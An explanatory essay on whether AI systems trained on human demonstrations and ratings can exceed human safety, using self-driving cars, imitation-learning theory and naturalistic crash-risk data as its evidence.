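# Can systems trained on human judgment become safer than the humans judging them?

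## What would it mean for human judgment to cap a machine's safety?

Engineers often train self-driving cars on recordings of people driving. Each recording pairs what the car's cameras showed with what the driver did next. The software learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, from millions of these pairs. Suppose some drivers were looking at their phones. One of them, reading a message at 40 miles an hour, brakes a second and a half late for a stopped van, and the car travels another 88 feet during the delay. The training data includes this late braking along with prompt braking by other drivers. A policy that copies the data faithfully will sometimes brake late too, even though phones don't distract it.

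The same worry applies beyond cars. Language models first learn to predict text that people wrote, and their developers then adjust them towards answers that people prefer. If a system learns human mistakes along with human competence, it would seem unable to become safer than the people it learned from. More generally, the ceiling claim is that a system trained on human judgment cannot perform better than the humans who supplied it.

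Researchers have flatly stated versions of the claim. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a performance "ceiling" that depends on the quality of the demonstrations and can remain "even with perfect imitation". Silver and Sutton, leading researchers in reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), wrote in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that reliance on human ratings usually leads to "an impenetrable ceiling". Yet systems trained to imitate an expert sometimes outperform that expert, and *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) lists how this could happen as a common point of confusion.

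### Demonstrations, ratings and outcomes

The training method in the phone case is behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, and the people in the recordings are its demonstrators. For each recorded situation s, the policy π gives some probability to the action a that the demonstrator took. Training adjusts the policy's internal settings θ to make the recorded actions as probable as possible:

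maximise over θ:  Σᵢ log π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ)

The logarithm heavily penalizes a policy for treating as impossible something that a demonstrator did. If 95 drivers in 100 brake promptly for the van and 5 brake late, and the cameras show the same street each time, the best score goes to a policy that brakes promptly with probability 0.95 and late with probability 0.05, regardless of whether anyone hit the van.

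A developer can instead ask people to judge driving. An evaluator watches two clips, A and B, and picks the better one. From many such choices the developer fits a reward model, a function r that predicts how highly evaluators would rate a behaviour. The usual link between choices and rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

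The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in rewards. Equal rewards give a 50% chance of preferring A, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The developer chooses the r that makes the recorded choices most probable, then trains the policy to earn a high r. These rewards reflect agreement among evaluators, which may or may not correspond to harm. If 95% of evaluators prefer a car that rolls through an empty junction to one that stops, rolling earns about 3 units more, regardless of its effect on the crash rate.

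Raters can also score options individually instead of comparing them in pairs. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) released a set of unusual road scenes from the driverless-taxi company Waymo. For each scene, trained raters scored three possible five-second paths for the car from 0 to 10. Every path started at 10 and lost two points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one point for needless braking or inefficiency. Raters could deduct more when a path had several faults. They could also scroll forward to see what other road users did next, which no driver can do.

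Outcome-based training replaces the human verdict with a measurement. A driving policy runs in a simulator that registers collisions, and training makes the actions that led to them less likely. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes a common two-stage recipe. Behaviour cloning first produces a competent baseline, which tends to have human-level performance and human-style biases because cloning optimises similarity to people. Reinforcement learning on rare and dangerous scenes, some of them synthetic, then rewards larger safety margins, smoothness and less need for human intervention.

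Reinforcement learning does not always mean learning from outcomes. In the public challenge that Waymo ran on its dataset, two entries used the same reinforcement learning algorithm with different rewards. Poutine earned reward for matching paths that raters liked, and AutoVLA for staying close to the recorded path. Neither reward took crashes into account. What people say can also count as an outcome. In Silver and Sutton's example, an expert who approves a cake recipe is prejudging it, while someone who eats the cake and says it was tasty is describing a consequence.

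### What counts as safe

Engineering standards define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and safety as freedom from unreasonable risk, according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025). For a driving policy this comes down to expected harm per unit of exposure, with miles as the usual unit:

expected harm per mile = Σₖ (rate of event k per mile) × (severity of event k)

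Rare events can dominate this sum. Suppose that over ten million miles, a policy has 100 scrapes with a severity of 1 each and one fatal crash with a severity of 10,000, for a total harm of 10,100. Halving the number of scrapes removes 50 units of harm. Cutting the rate of fatal crashes by 1% removes 100, twice as much, though a passenger would never notice the change.

Behaviour cloning, by contrast, weights every recorded moment equally. Xu and colleagues searched about 6.4 million miles of driving logs for unusual and challenging scenes. Their automatic filter kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1%, and human reviewers then threw out 70% of that, leaving about 0.03%. A policy could be badly wrong in all those scenes and still match the recordings almost perfectly on average. Rating scales can also understate differences in severity. On the raters' scale, a single near miss loses two points, as much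 as one needless brake and one hesitation combined.

Dangerous events are rare, which also makes safety slow to measure. In its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026), on safety principles for self-driving vehicles, the British government declined to set a numerical target, partly because early deployments will be too small to yield statistically significant results. Instead of setting a maximum rate of dangerous events, testers can put the car through a set of difficult scenarios and compare it with a reference driver in each, an alternative that Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) discuss in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*. Someone still has to decide which driver to use as the reference.

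### Which human sets the level

The average driver is the obvious choice for the ceiling, but sets a low standard. The average includes people who are distracted, impaired or drunk, as *Automated vehicles* points out, along with people who can drive well but are not always careful. On this reading, the ceiling claim means that a policy cannot be safer than its average demonstrator.

For a pure copy there is a short proof, which Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, gave for an idealised setting. Let k demonstrators face the same situations, with each equally likely to supply the recorded action, and let the data be unlimited. The policy that makes the data most probable is then the average of the demonstrators' own policies, f̄ = (f₁ + … + f_k) / k. Write R for expected reward, which in driving could be the negative of expected harm. Since R is linear in the probabilities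 of the actions,

R(f̄) = (R(f₁) + … + R(f_k)) / k ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

A policy that takes each action as often as its demonstrators did, including braking late, does exactly as well as they do on average, and so no better than the best of them. The proof of this does not cover other policies, such as one that always takes the most probable action. It also treats each decision separately, whereas on a road, braking late once changes the next situation.

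Zhang and colleagues use the term "transcendence" only when a policy's expected reward exceeds that of every individual who supplied data. This threshold depends on who happens to be in the dataset. Adding one superb driver to ten thousand ordinary ones could raise it a good deal while hardly changing the policy.

Regulators have set the standard above the average driver and below the best. The first global regulation for fully autonomous driving, which a United Nations forum adopted in June 2026, requires systems to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The British draft would require them to match "careful and competent" drivers. Nobody has defined that phrase precisely, and the British consultation relies on lists of behaviours such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules.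 The Dutch vehicle authority is more concrete, at least for automated lane-keeping, and describes a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

A different standard is an ordinary person at their most attentive. Waymo's reference driver is a model of someone unimpaired whose eyes are already on the conflict, with response times and manoeuvres based on human data. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, this model driver prevented 84% of the serious-injury risk when put in the position of the road user who had to respond. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that no current driver performs at this level, since everybody sometimes looks away from the road. The model also simulates braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps whichever turns out best, while a real driver has to choose without knowing how each option will turn out.

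If this driver is the ceiling, the phone case is no longer persuasive, because the standard excludes lapses like looking at a phone. A policy that never exceeded this ceiling could still be safer than every living driver.

A model can also learn to copy a group of people, and *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how it might outperform each of them. Their independent mistakes can cancel out, as they do in a vote. The model can also follow whichever members know the topic, or combine what different members know into an answer that none of them had.

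Majority voting reduces some errors more than others. If three drivers each look away from the road 5% of the time, independently of one another, a majority of them is looking away only about 0.7% of the time. Looking away is an idiosyncratic error in this case, meaning that it varies between people or moments and shrinks when many people's judgments are combined. If all three drivers speed on the same stretch because everyone speeds there, the majority speeds too, which makes speeding a shared error. So if a machine's safety is capped at the level of the group's combined judgment, the errors that remain are mostly shared ones.

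All of these standards concern what people do, which may differ from what they approve of. A driver who texts may well mark down a stranger for texting. For a system trained on ratings, the proposed ceiling is therefore the safety of the driving that evaluators endorse, which their own crash records do not measure. Xu and colleagues compared 19 entries to their challenge on closeness to the recorded path and on agreement with the raters, and found that the two were only mildly related. One entry was among the closest to the recorded path but scored below most others with the raters, and another showed the reverse pattern. These results suggest that a policy trained to match what people do will not automatically match what they approve of, or vice versa, although the comparison is imperfect because the recordings mixed human and automated driving.

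### The claim as an argument

With the terms fixed, the ceiling claim for driving runs as follows.

1. *Source.* Everything the system learns about safe driving comes from what people did or from how they rated it.
2. *Quality.* The driving that people rate highly is no safer than the driving they do.
3. *Target.* From demonstrations the system learns what people did, mistakes included, and not what they were trying to do.
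4. *Transmission.* The mistakes in the demonstrations and ratings reach the policy at full strength.
5. *Execution.* The machine perceives the road and carries out its decisions no better than the people did.
6. *Conclusion.* Therefore the policy's expected harm per mile is at least as high as theirs.

The word "theirs" does not specify which humans are meant. The argument may be sound for the average demonstrator and fail for the most attentive one, or the reverse, so a reply that refutes one version may not refute another.

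Each proposed way for a machine to exceed the cap challenges one of the argument's premises. Training on collisions, in simulation or on the road, contradicts Source. The view that people judge driving better than they drive contradicts Quality. Methods that infer what an imperfect driver was trying to do, and then do it more competently, contradict Target. Pooling many demonstrators contradicts Transmission, because some of their mistakes cancel out. Using a weak judge to train a stronger system also contradicts Transmission, because a capable learner may pick up what is sound in the judge's verdicts without adopting the errors. A car that has cameras on every side and never gets tired is a reason to doubt Execution. If Execution is false, such a car could be safer than people for reasons that have little to do with its training.

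Choosing better demonstrators is consistent with the argument that human judgment caps a machine's safety. Under the British draft principles, any data from human drivers should sufficiently represent people who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. If developers follow that advice, the cap may well rise, but only because more careful people now set it.

The conclusion is also consistent with a policy doing worse than its sources. This could happen through over-optimisation, for example, where a developer trains the policy so far towards a high predicted rating that its true quality falls.

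Silver and Sutton were thinking more about ability than safety. Their concern was theorems and scientific breakthroughs that no one yet knows and that a human rater might fail to recognise. Safer driving may require much less than a discovery. Nearly every driver knows how to brake promptly for a stopped van, and usually does. How tightly human judgment limits safety on the road depends a good deal on how much of the harm comes from drivers occasionally failing to do what they know how to do, and how much comes from habits that almost all drivers share.

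## How do human drivers fail, and how often?

Police reports give only a rough idea of what drivers were doing before they crashed. The officer arrives afterwards, and a driver who was reading a message has reason not to mention it. Drowsiness is just as easy to miss. Official US statistics record it in 1–2% of crashes, but *Prevalence of Drowsy Driving Crashes* (Owens, Dingus and colleagues, 2018) found it in 8.8% of the crashes it examined. The study used video to measure how much of the time drivers' eyes were nearly closed in the last minutes before a crash. The video came from a naturalistic driving study, in which volunteers let researchers install cameras in their cars and then drove as usual.

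### Filming ordinary drivers

Participants in these studies drive without an experimenter in the car. *Association of Photopic and Mesopic Contrast Sensitivity in older drivers* describes a set-up in which each car carries radar, satellite positioning, motion sensors and four cameras, one pointed at the driver's face. Trained analysts watch the video from moments when the car suddenly changed speed or position, a safety system such as anti-lock braking came on, or the driver pressed a button to flag an incident. Participants seem to get used to the equipment quickly.

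The first large American study of this kind, the 100-Car study, followed 102 drivers around northern Virginia and Washington for a year. They drove 2 million miles but had few crashes. After cleaning the data, *Analysis of factors affecting crash under risk scenarios* had 68 crashes and 760 near-crashes, in which the driver avoided a crash by braking or swerving hard. Researchers often pooled the two to have more events to analyze. But a driver in a near-crash reacted in time, so near-crashes may have different causes, and SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, warns that including them can bias the results.

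The Second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2) was large enough for researchers to study crashes alone. It recorded 3,542 drivers on 5.5 million trips at six sites, from rural Pennsylvania to Seattle, according to *The Impact of Line-of-Sight and Connected Vehicle Technology*. Most of the driving took place between 2010 and 2013, and each driver took part for one or two years. Virginia Tech's *Researchers determine driver risks using large-scale, crash-only naturalistic database* (2016) puts the total at more than 35 million miles, while Dingus lists 32.5 million in *Naturalistic Driving Studies Fatigue Results*. The cameras recorded more than 1,600 crashes, though the AAA Foundation's brief on drowsy driving classes 628 of them as low-risk tyre strikes.

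### What raises the risk of a crash

Dingus, Guo, Hankey and colleagues (2016), in *Driver crash risk factors and prevalence evaluation using naturalistic driving data*, analysed the 905 SHRP 2 crashes that caused injury or property damage. Almost 90% of them involved at least one driver-related factor, such as an error, impairment, fatigue or distraction. Drivers do many of the same things on trips that end safely, so we can learn little about crash risk from this figure alone. For comparison, the researchers also examined 19,732 randomly chosen short clips of uneventful driving, with more clips from people who drove more.

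They compared the two sets using odds ratios. An odds ratio divides the odds of finding a factor in a crash by the odds of finding it in ordinary driving. Richard Young, a driving safety consultant who later re-analysed the data, gives the original counts for distraction. As Young, in *Adjusted Crash Odds Ratio Estimates of Driver Behavior Errors*, reports, it appeared in 618 of the 905 crashes and 10,247 of the 19,732 ordinary clips, so

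odds ratio = (618 / 287) ÷ (10,247 / 9,485) ≈ 2.0

The National Academies explain that an odds ratio approximates the relative risk when the outcome is rare, as crashes are. Per minute of driving, a distracted driver was about twice as likely to crash.

The study compared risky behaviour with model driving, meaning clips in which analysts had verified that the driver was alert, attentive and sober. Drivers who were visibly angry, sad, crying or agitated had nearly ten times the risk of model drivers. Speeding multiplied the risk by 12.8 (95% confidence interval 10.1 to 16.2). Impairment as a whole, which covers apparent drug or alcohol use, drowsiness and strong emotion, multiplied it by 5.2, according to the medical digest NEJM Journal Watch. The risk from phones varied by task, with odds ratios of 2.2 for talking on a handheld phone, 6.1 for texting and 12.2 for dialling, according to Likelier,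 a website that catalogues published risk estimates.

### How many crashes would disappear?

A very dangerous behaviour can cause few crashes if hardly anyone does it. Let p be the share of driving time that involves some factor, and RR the relative risk while it is present. If drivers without the factor crash at rate r, the average rate across all driving is r × (1 + p(RR − 1)). Removing the factor brings the average down to r, so the share of crashes that disappears, called the attributable fraction, is

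attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

If drivers are distracted for half of all driving time and distraction doubles their risk, this gives 0.5 / 1.5, or one third. The measured figures give similar results for distraction and let us compare it with other factors.

| Factor | Share of ordinary driving | Relative risk | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distraction | 51.9% | 2.0 | 34% |
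| Speeding | 2.77% | 12.8 | 25% |
| Impairment, including drowsiness and strong emotion | 1.92% | 5.2 | 7% |

These fractions overlap, since a driver can speed while distracted, so they don't add up to a total.

The formula also attributes all of the extra risk to the factor. For distraction, it assumes that drivers who put their phones away would crash as rarely as drivers who weren't using one. This may be too optimistic. *Rethinking Cell Phone Use While Driving* found that phone use among young drivers belongs to a wider pattern of risky driving, and someone who texts and tailgates will still tailgate without the phone. The bias can also run the other way, because drivers choose when to use their phones. SWOV notes that they use them more while waiting at traffic lights than in complex traffic, which would make texting look safer than it is. Virginia Tech even found a lower risk among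 drivers interacting with a child in the back seat, probably because parents drive more carefully with a child in the car.

Young takes the objection much further. *Talking on a Wireless Cellular Device While Driving* examined the undistracted drivers who served as the comparison group. They were making errors such as speeding in 60% of their crashes and 8% of their clips of ordinary driving, so Young questions whether this should be called "model driving". *Removing Biases from Crash Odds Ratio Estimates of Secondary Tasks* (Young, 2017) filtered out these errors and any additional distractions, and most of the odds ratios for single activities then fell below 1. The extra risk came from combinations, such as two distractions at once or a distraction together with a driving error. For the 100-Car data, *Revised Odds Ratio Estimates of Secondary Tasks* (Young, 2015) estimated that crashes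 and near-crashes would rise by 24–34% if drivers gave up every secondary task.

If looking down at a phone makes a driver drift or turn badly, then excluding clips with driving errors also excludes the harm the phone caused. Young replies that the errors tend to begin before short tasks do. That may be true of speeding, but it seems less plausible for a missed hazard.

Comparing each driver's crashes with the same person's ordinary driving avoids some of the dispute, because reckless drivers are then compared with themselves rather than with safer drivers. The AAA Foundation applied this method to SHRP 2 and found an odds ratio of 2.22 for texting and 1.83 (95% interval 1.03 to 3.25) for all phone tasks that need eyes and hands. Texting still looks dangerous, but much less so than under the original estimate of 6.1. One third is probably too high an estimate of what removing distraction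 would achieve, and nobody has a precise figure to replace it.

The figure for speeding seems to mix two different behaviours. When Young separated them and removed other errors, impairments and distractions, breaking the speed limit had an odds ratio of 5.4, and driving below the limit but too fast for the conditions had one of 71.5. Hindsight may have inflated the second figure, since an analyst who has just watched a car slide off a wet bend will readily judge that it was going too fast. Still, Han and Guo (2024) also found judgment important in another re-analysis, *Risk Factors Re-evaluation with Bayesian Network Using SHRP 2 Data*, which considered 24 possible factors together and ranked judgment error first and visual distraction fifth. When a judgment error coincided with heavy traffic, a junction, traffic controls and a slope, the probability of a safety-critical event was 9.69 times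 as high as when all five factors were at their safe levels.

### Why automation would not prevent 94% of crashes

People who expect driverless cars to end most crashes often say that human error causes 94% of them. The number comes from *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), a statistical summary by Santokh Singh for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator. Investigators examined 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007, and the agency weighted them to represent about 2.2 million nationwide. For each crash, the investigators recorded a single critical reason, the immediate reason for the final event leading to the collision. They assigned it to a driver in 94% of cases.

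NHTSA itself warned against reading this as a share of causes. In a passage quoted in Streetsblog's *The 94% Solution* (2020), the agency describes the critical reason as "often the last failure in the causal chain" and says that it implies neither cause nor fault. If a driver crashes after running a stop sign hidden by an overgrown hedge, the driver gets the critical reason, although trimming the hedge would also have prevented the crash. The sample also covers only crashes between 6 a.m. and midnight that brought out an ambulance crew and left at least one vehicle needing a tow, as Mueller points out in *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety* (2022). It therefore misses the small hours, when many drunk and exhausted people are on the road.

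Even if drivers did cause 94% of crashes, replacing them with machines might not prevent all those crashes, because machines can also fail at driving. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Insurance Journal's *Autonomous Vehicle Design Should Take Nothing for Granted* (2020) recounts that the system struggled to identify her, then failed to predict that she would cross its path and didn't carry out the right evasive manoeuvre.

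Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020), in *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, used the same crashes to estimate how many a machine would prevent if it saw better than people but otherwise drove like them. They sorted the drivers' contributions into five groups: failures to perceive a hazard, wrong predictions about other road users, bad plans and decisions, poor control of the car, and incapacity, such as falling asleep. They then assumed that every vehicle was self-driving, and removed only the crashes that resulted purely from perception errors or involved an incapacitated driver. This eliminated about a third of the crashes, according to *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020), published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), where all three worked. Bad plans and decisions, including speeding and illegal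 manoeuvres, contributed to about 40% of the crashes studied.

Good sensors and constant alertness might not prevent the remaining two thirds of crashes on their own. Transport Topics reported that, according to Cicchino, cars programmed to obey every traffic law would prevent more of these crashes than cars that drive more like people. Passengers may dislike cars that obey every law, since they often want to get there faster.

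One third is a rough figure even on these assumptions. It depends on the machine having perfect perception, which the car in Tempe didn't have. On the other hand, it leaves out crashes in which a driver was both speeding and slow to see a hazard, although seeing the hazard sooner might have prevented some of them. For the ceiling claim, the analysis suggests that a car could copy human decisions, even the bad ones, and still have noticeably fewer crashes than people because it would always be watching the road.

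### Crashes per mile

NHTSA's national data measure how often people crash, which these fractions don't. Americans drove about 3.25 trillion miles in 2023. Police recorded about 6.1 million crashes, which injured 2.4 million people and killed 40,901. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, and 75 injuries and 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles. The agency's early estimate of the 2024 death rate was slightly lower, at 1.20. At the 2023 rate, someone who drives 13,000 miles a year would take about 6,000 years to drive the average distance per death.

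A driverless taxi fleet needs a closer human benchmark than the national average, which includes lorries, motorcycles and empty rural highways. Analysts take police crash records from the cities where the fleet operates, keep the same kinds of road and vehicle, and divide by the miles that people drove there. They also have to count vehicles instead of crashes, because a fleet's record includes every crash that any of its cars is in, whoever caused it. Otherwise, two human drivers who hit each other would count as only one crash. If the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, then 1.9 crashes per million miles means about 3.4 crash involvements per million vehicle miles.

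Unreported crashes make people look safer than they are. Two drivers who scrape bumpers often exchange details and go home, while US regulators require driverless car companies to report many minor collisions. NHTSA's economists estimate that about 32% of crashes with non-fatal injuries never reach police records, and about 60% of crashes that only damage property. If a share u of crashes goes unreported, the corrected benchmark is

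corrected rate = police-reported rate / (1 − u)

Correcting for unreported crashes multiplies the human injury rate by about 1.5 and the property damage rate by 2.5. If the estimate of unreported crashes is too high, the human benchmark will also be too high, and the driverless fleet will look safer by comparison than it is. The risk of this error is greatest for minor crashes, which need the largest correction. Deaths need almost no correction, but a small fleet will have too few of them to compare.

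The SHRP 2 recordings help show how many crashes are missing from police reports. They captured 905 crashes over 32 to 35 million miles, or 26 to 28 per million miles, about eight times the rate of police-reported crash involvements. Some of the gap arises because the study deliberately recruited many young and old drivers, who crash more. Much of it probably consists of bumps that nobody would report. Crash rates are therefore hard to compare unless they count the same kinds of events.

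A benchmark built from police data describes the average driver, including lapses. Some developers instead use models of a driver who is always attentive. The naturalistic data describe people who agreed to be filmed, who may be more careful than others or more confident in their driving. They all lived near one of six American sites, and phones have changed since 2013. Cameras also fail to detect drunk drivers who look sober.

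The largest limitation of SHRP 2 is that most of its crashes were minor. At 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, the study's 35 million miles would be expected to produce less than half a death. Fatal crashes have a different mix of causes. By NHTSA's count, 30% of traffic deaths in 2023 occurred in crashes involving a driver over the legal alcohol limit, whereas all visible impairment accounts for about 7% of crashes in SHRP 2. Weighting crashes by harm would rank drunk driving much higher among the causes.

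### Which errors do drivers share?

Pooling many drivers removes errors that vary from driver to driver much better than errors they share, so it matters which kind causes crashes. The causes of crashes fall roughly into four groups.

| Kind of error | Example | Idiosyncratic or shared |
|---|---|---|
| Lapse | Looking at a phone as the van ahead stops | Mostly idiosyncratic |
| Impairment | Driving drunk, exhausted or in a rage | Mostly idiosyncratic |
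| Deliberate risk-taking | Speeding or making an illegal turn to save time | Often shared |
| Misjudgment | Taking a wet bend too fast, or pulling into too small a gap | Some of each |

How much pooling drivers' judgments would reduce lapses depends on which distractions count. If three drivers are each distracted 52% of the time, independently, a majority of them is distracted 53% of the time, so pooling doesn't help. But that 52% includes activities that don't clearly raise risk, such as talking to passengers, which took up 12.2% of drivers' time in SWOV's figures. Drivers spent only 1.8% of their time browsing, texting or dialling on a phone, and a majority of three independent drivers would be doing that about 0.1% of the time. In a lapse, the driver is usually looking away from the road ahead. Dingus found very few SHRP 2 crashes in which the driver was simply looking ahead and reacted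 late or not at all.

Impairment is even rarer, at about 2% of ordinary driving, but it is concentrated at certain times. At two in the morning on a Saturday, a large share of the drivers on a given road may be drunk or tired, so fewer of their mistakes will cancel out.

When drivers take risks deliberately, they often follow local custom, which newcomers soon pick up. Misjudgments vary more from driver to driver, and one may misread a gap that most would have judged correctly. But some misjudgments come from limits of vision that all people share, such as difficulty judging the speed of a distant oncoming car.

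Nobody has measured how much of the total harm comes from habits most drivers share and how much from individual failures. The crashes that Mueller and colleagues removed, about a third, came mostly from lapses and impairment. The 40% that involved bad plans and decisions came from both shared habits and individual recklessness. The split would also differ for deaths, where alcohol plays a larger part.

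Errors that most drivers share are also the hardest to find with naturalistic data. Analysts marked speeding in only 2.77% of ordinary driving, but Virginia Tech describes the behaviour as travelling "well above the speed limit", so someone going a few miles an hour over, like everybody else, probably counted as driving normally. An odds ratio also needs a comparison group, and if nearly all drivers on a stretch of road follow the car in front too closely, there are hardly any clips of drivers who don't. Measuring the harm from such a habit takes an outside intervention, such as a new speed limit or a camera, that changes most drivers' behaviour at once.

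## Does a copy of human driving repeat human errors?

Behaviour cloning can produce a policy that is less safe than its average demonstrator, about as safe, or safer, even from the same recordings. The outcome depends on how closely the policy fits the recordings, what it does in situations missing from them, and how it chooses an action from the probabilities it has learned.

### A perfect copy is only average

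As the earlier proof from Zhang and colleagues showed, a policy that fits its recordings perfectly does only as well as its demonstrators do on average. The proof rests on the fact that the best-fitting policy is the average of the demonstrators. To see why this holds, take a single situation, and write f̄(a) for the average probability that the demonstrators give to action a, and f(a) for the policy's probability. With unlimited data, behaviour cloning minimises the cross-entropy

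H(f̄, f) = −Σₐ f̄(a) log f(a) = H(f̄) + KL(f̄ ‖ f)

The term H(f̄) is the demonstrators' unpredictability, which does not depend on the policy. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the policy is from the average demonstrator. It is never negative and equals zero only when the two are identical, so the best fit is f = f̄.

Suppose three drivers supply equal amounts of data and brake late for 1%, 4% and 10% of stopped vehicles. A perfect copy of their combined driving would brake late for 5%, making it safer than the worst driver but more dangerous than the other two. More data from the same three drivers wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes unlimited data.

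The proof also assumes that each demonstrator is equally likely to have supplied the data in every situation. Abreu and colleagues drop this assumption, and a plain copy can then do better. Suppose one driver makes mistakes in 1% of snowy situations and 10% of city ones, and another has the reverse record. On a test that is half snow and half city, each makes mistakes 5.5% of the time. If the snow driver supplied 90% of the snow recordings and the city driver 90% of the city recordings, the copy's error rate in both settings is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%, which is lower than either driver's overall rate.

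For two demonstrators a and b, Abreu and colleagues show that this can happen only if

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

where r is each person's expected reward in a situation and g is the share of the data there that came from them. On the whole, people must supply more of the data where they are better. Road data may sometimes show the opposite pattern. Late on a Saturday night many careful drivers are at home, so drunk and tired people may supply an unusually large share of the recordings.

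### Small errors can compound

Real policies don't fit their data perfectly, and a driving error changes the situation the policy has to handle next. If a cloned policy steers slightly too far right, the car ends up closer to the kerb than the demonstrators usually drove. The policy has few examples of how to get back from there, so its next action is more likely to be wrong and may take the car even further from anything in the recordings.

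Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let ε be the probability that the policy departs from the demonstrator's action, averaged over the situations the demonstrator met. A drive consists of T decisions, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total. Then

J(policy) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²ε

While the policy stays in familiar situations, it makes at most about Tε mistakes. In the worst case, the first mistake leads to a situation from which it never recovers, and it then incurs the maximum loss at each of up to T remaining decisions. Multiplying Tε by T gives the bound.

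A policy that acts 20 times a second makes 1,200 decisions in a minute. With an error rate of one in a million, the bound allows 1.44 units of extra cost, whereas mistakes that did no lasting damage would add only 0.0012. If the drive is ten times as long, the bound grows a hundredfold, while the cost of mistakes without lasting damage grows tenfold. The bound describes a worst case, and researchers have constructed problems in which the cost does grow this fast.

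More recordings of good driving may help little, because they mostly show the same familiar situations. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), a method that collects data in the situations the policy itself reaches.

1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the policy drive, and record the situations it gets into.
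3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, train again, and repeat from step 2.

After enough rounds, at least one of the resulting policies satisfies

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε + a constant

Here ε is the error rate in the situations that the policies reach during training, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A small drift within a lane has a low u because a good driver can easily correct it, while driving off a bridge has a high u because advice about what to do next would not help. When mistakes are recoverable, the extra cost grows in proportion to the length of the drive instead of its square.

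Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game with a track that floats in space, so a kart that drifts too far falls off. A human expert demonstrated the steering. The ordinary copy kept falling off no matter how many laps it learned from, because the laps were much alike and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds, and never after 15. In Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program, the ordinary copy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from a distance, so its recordings never showed Mario standing right next to a wall.

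DAgger's guarantee limits how much worse than the expert the copy can perform, but it doesn't promise that the copy will perform better. DAgger also needs someone to say what to do in every bad situation the copy gets into, which may be impractical on a public road.

Later theory suggests that plain behaviour cloning is less fragile than the quadratic bound implies. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied cloning with the usual logarithmic score and measured how well the policy reproduces whole trajectories, rather than counting individual wrong actions. If the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, and the policy uses one set of learned parameters throughout the drive, the bound on its loss grows in proportion to T. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with rewards put on a common scale, the copy did no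 worse relative to the expert on longer tasks.

Human drivers don't fit the first condition, because some brake promptly and others brake late for a van that appears the same on camera. Foster and colleagues prove that quadratic growth is unavoidable in general for inconsistent experts like these, though growth can be linear when mistakes are recoverable. Their analysis also assumes that the policy can represent the expert exactly. That assumption fails when the network's input lacks something the driver saw, such as a pedestrian's face in a mirror.

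### Learning the wrong reason

A copy can also make mistakes that no demonstrator made. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera that films both the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly in the recordings, so the policy can learn to brake when the light is on and ignore pedestrians. When that policy drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car never brakes. If engineers hide the dashboard from the camera, the policy has to learn to brake for pedestrians instead.

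The same thing can happen without a dashboard light. A car's recent movements also predict what the driver will do next, because people who are braking usually continue to brake. De Haan and colleagues point to an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, which compared two driving policies that differed only in whether they received the car's past positions. The policy that received them was better at predicting human driving that wasn't in its training data, but it averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4 for the other policy and needed more than twice as many interventions. The collision counts varied widely between runs, but the policy with past positions also drove less far, at 145 units against 269.

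To find the true causes, de Haan and colleagues trained a single network that could act on any subset of its inputs. Each of the 2ⁿ subsets of n inputs is a different guess about what the expert was responding to. They either let the network drive using different subsets and measured its reward, or asked an expert about the situations in which its actions varied most between subsets. Asking the expert in this way took far fewer questions than DAgger. A policy that ignores the dashboard light does well in either test, but on the recordings alone it would look no better than one that relies on the light.

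### How much worse are real copies?

Closed-loop tests, in which a planner's actions change what it meets next, confirm that copying human driving accurately and driving well are different skills. In *Sequence of Expert*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained several planners on nuPlan, a public benchmark based on more than 1,500 hours of driving in Las Vegas, Pittsburgh, Boston and Singapore. The planners that copied most accurately were often not the ones that drove best. As training went on, copying accuracy improved steadily but driving scores went up and down, and the best driving often came from an earlier stage. Networks that differed only in their random starting values copied about equally well but failed in different situations. Switching back and forth between two such networks during a drive improved the results, apparently because one could recover from the other's drift.

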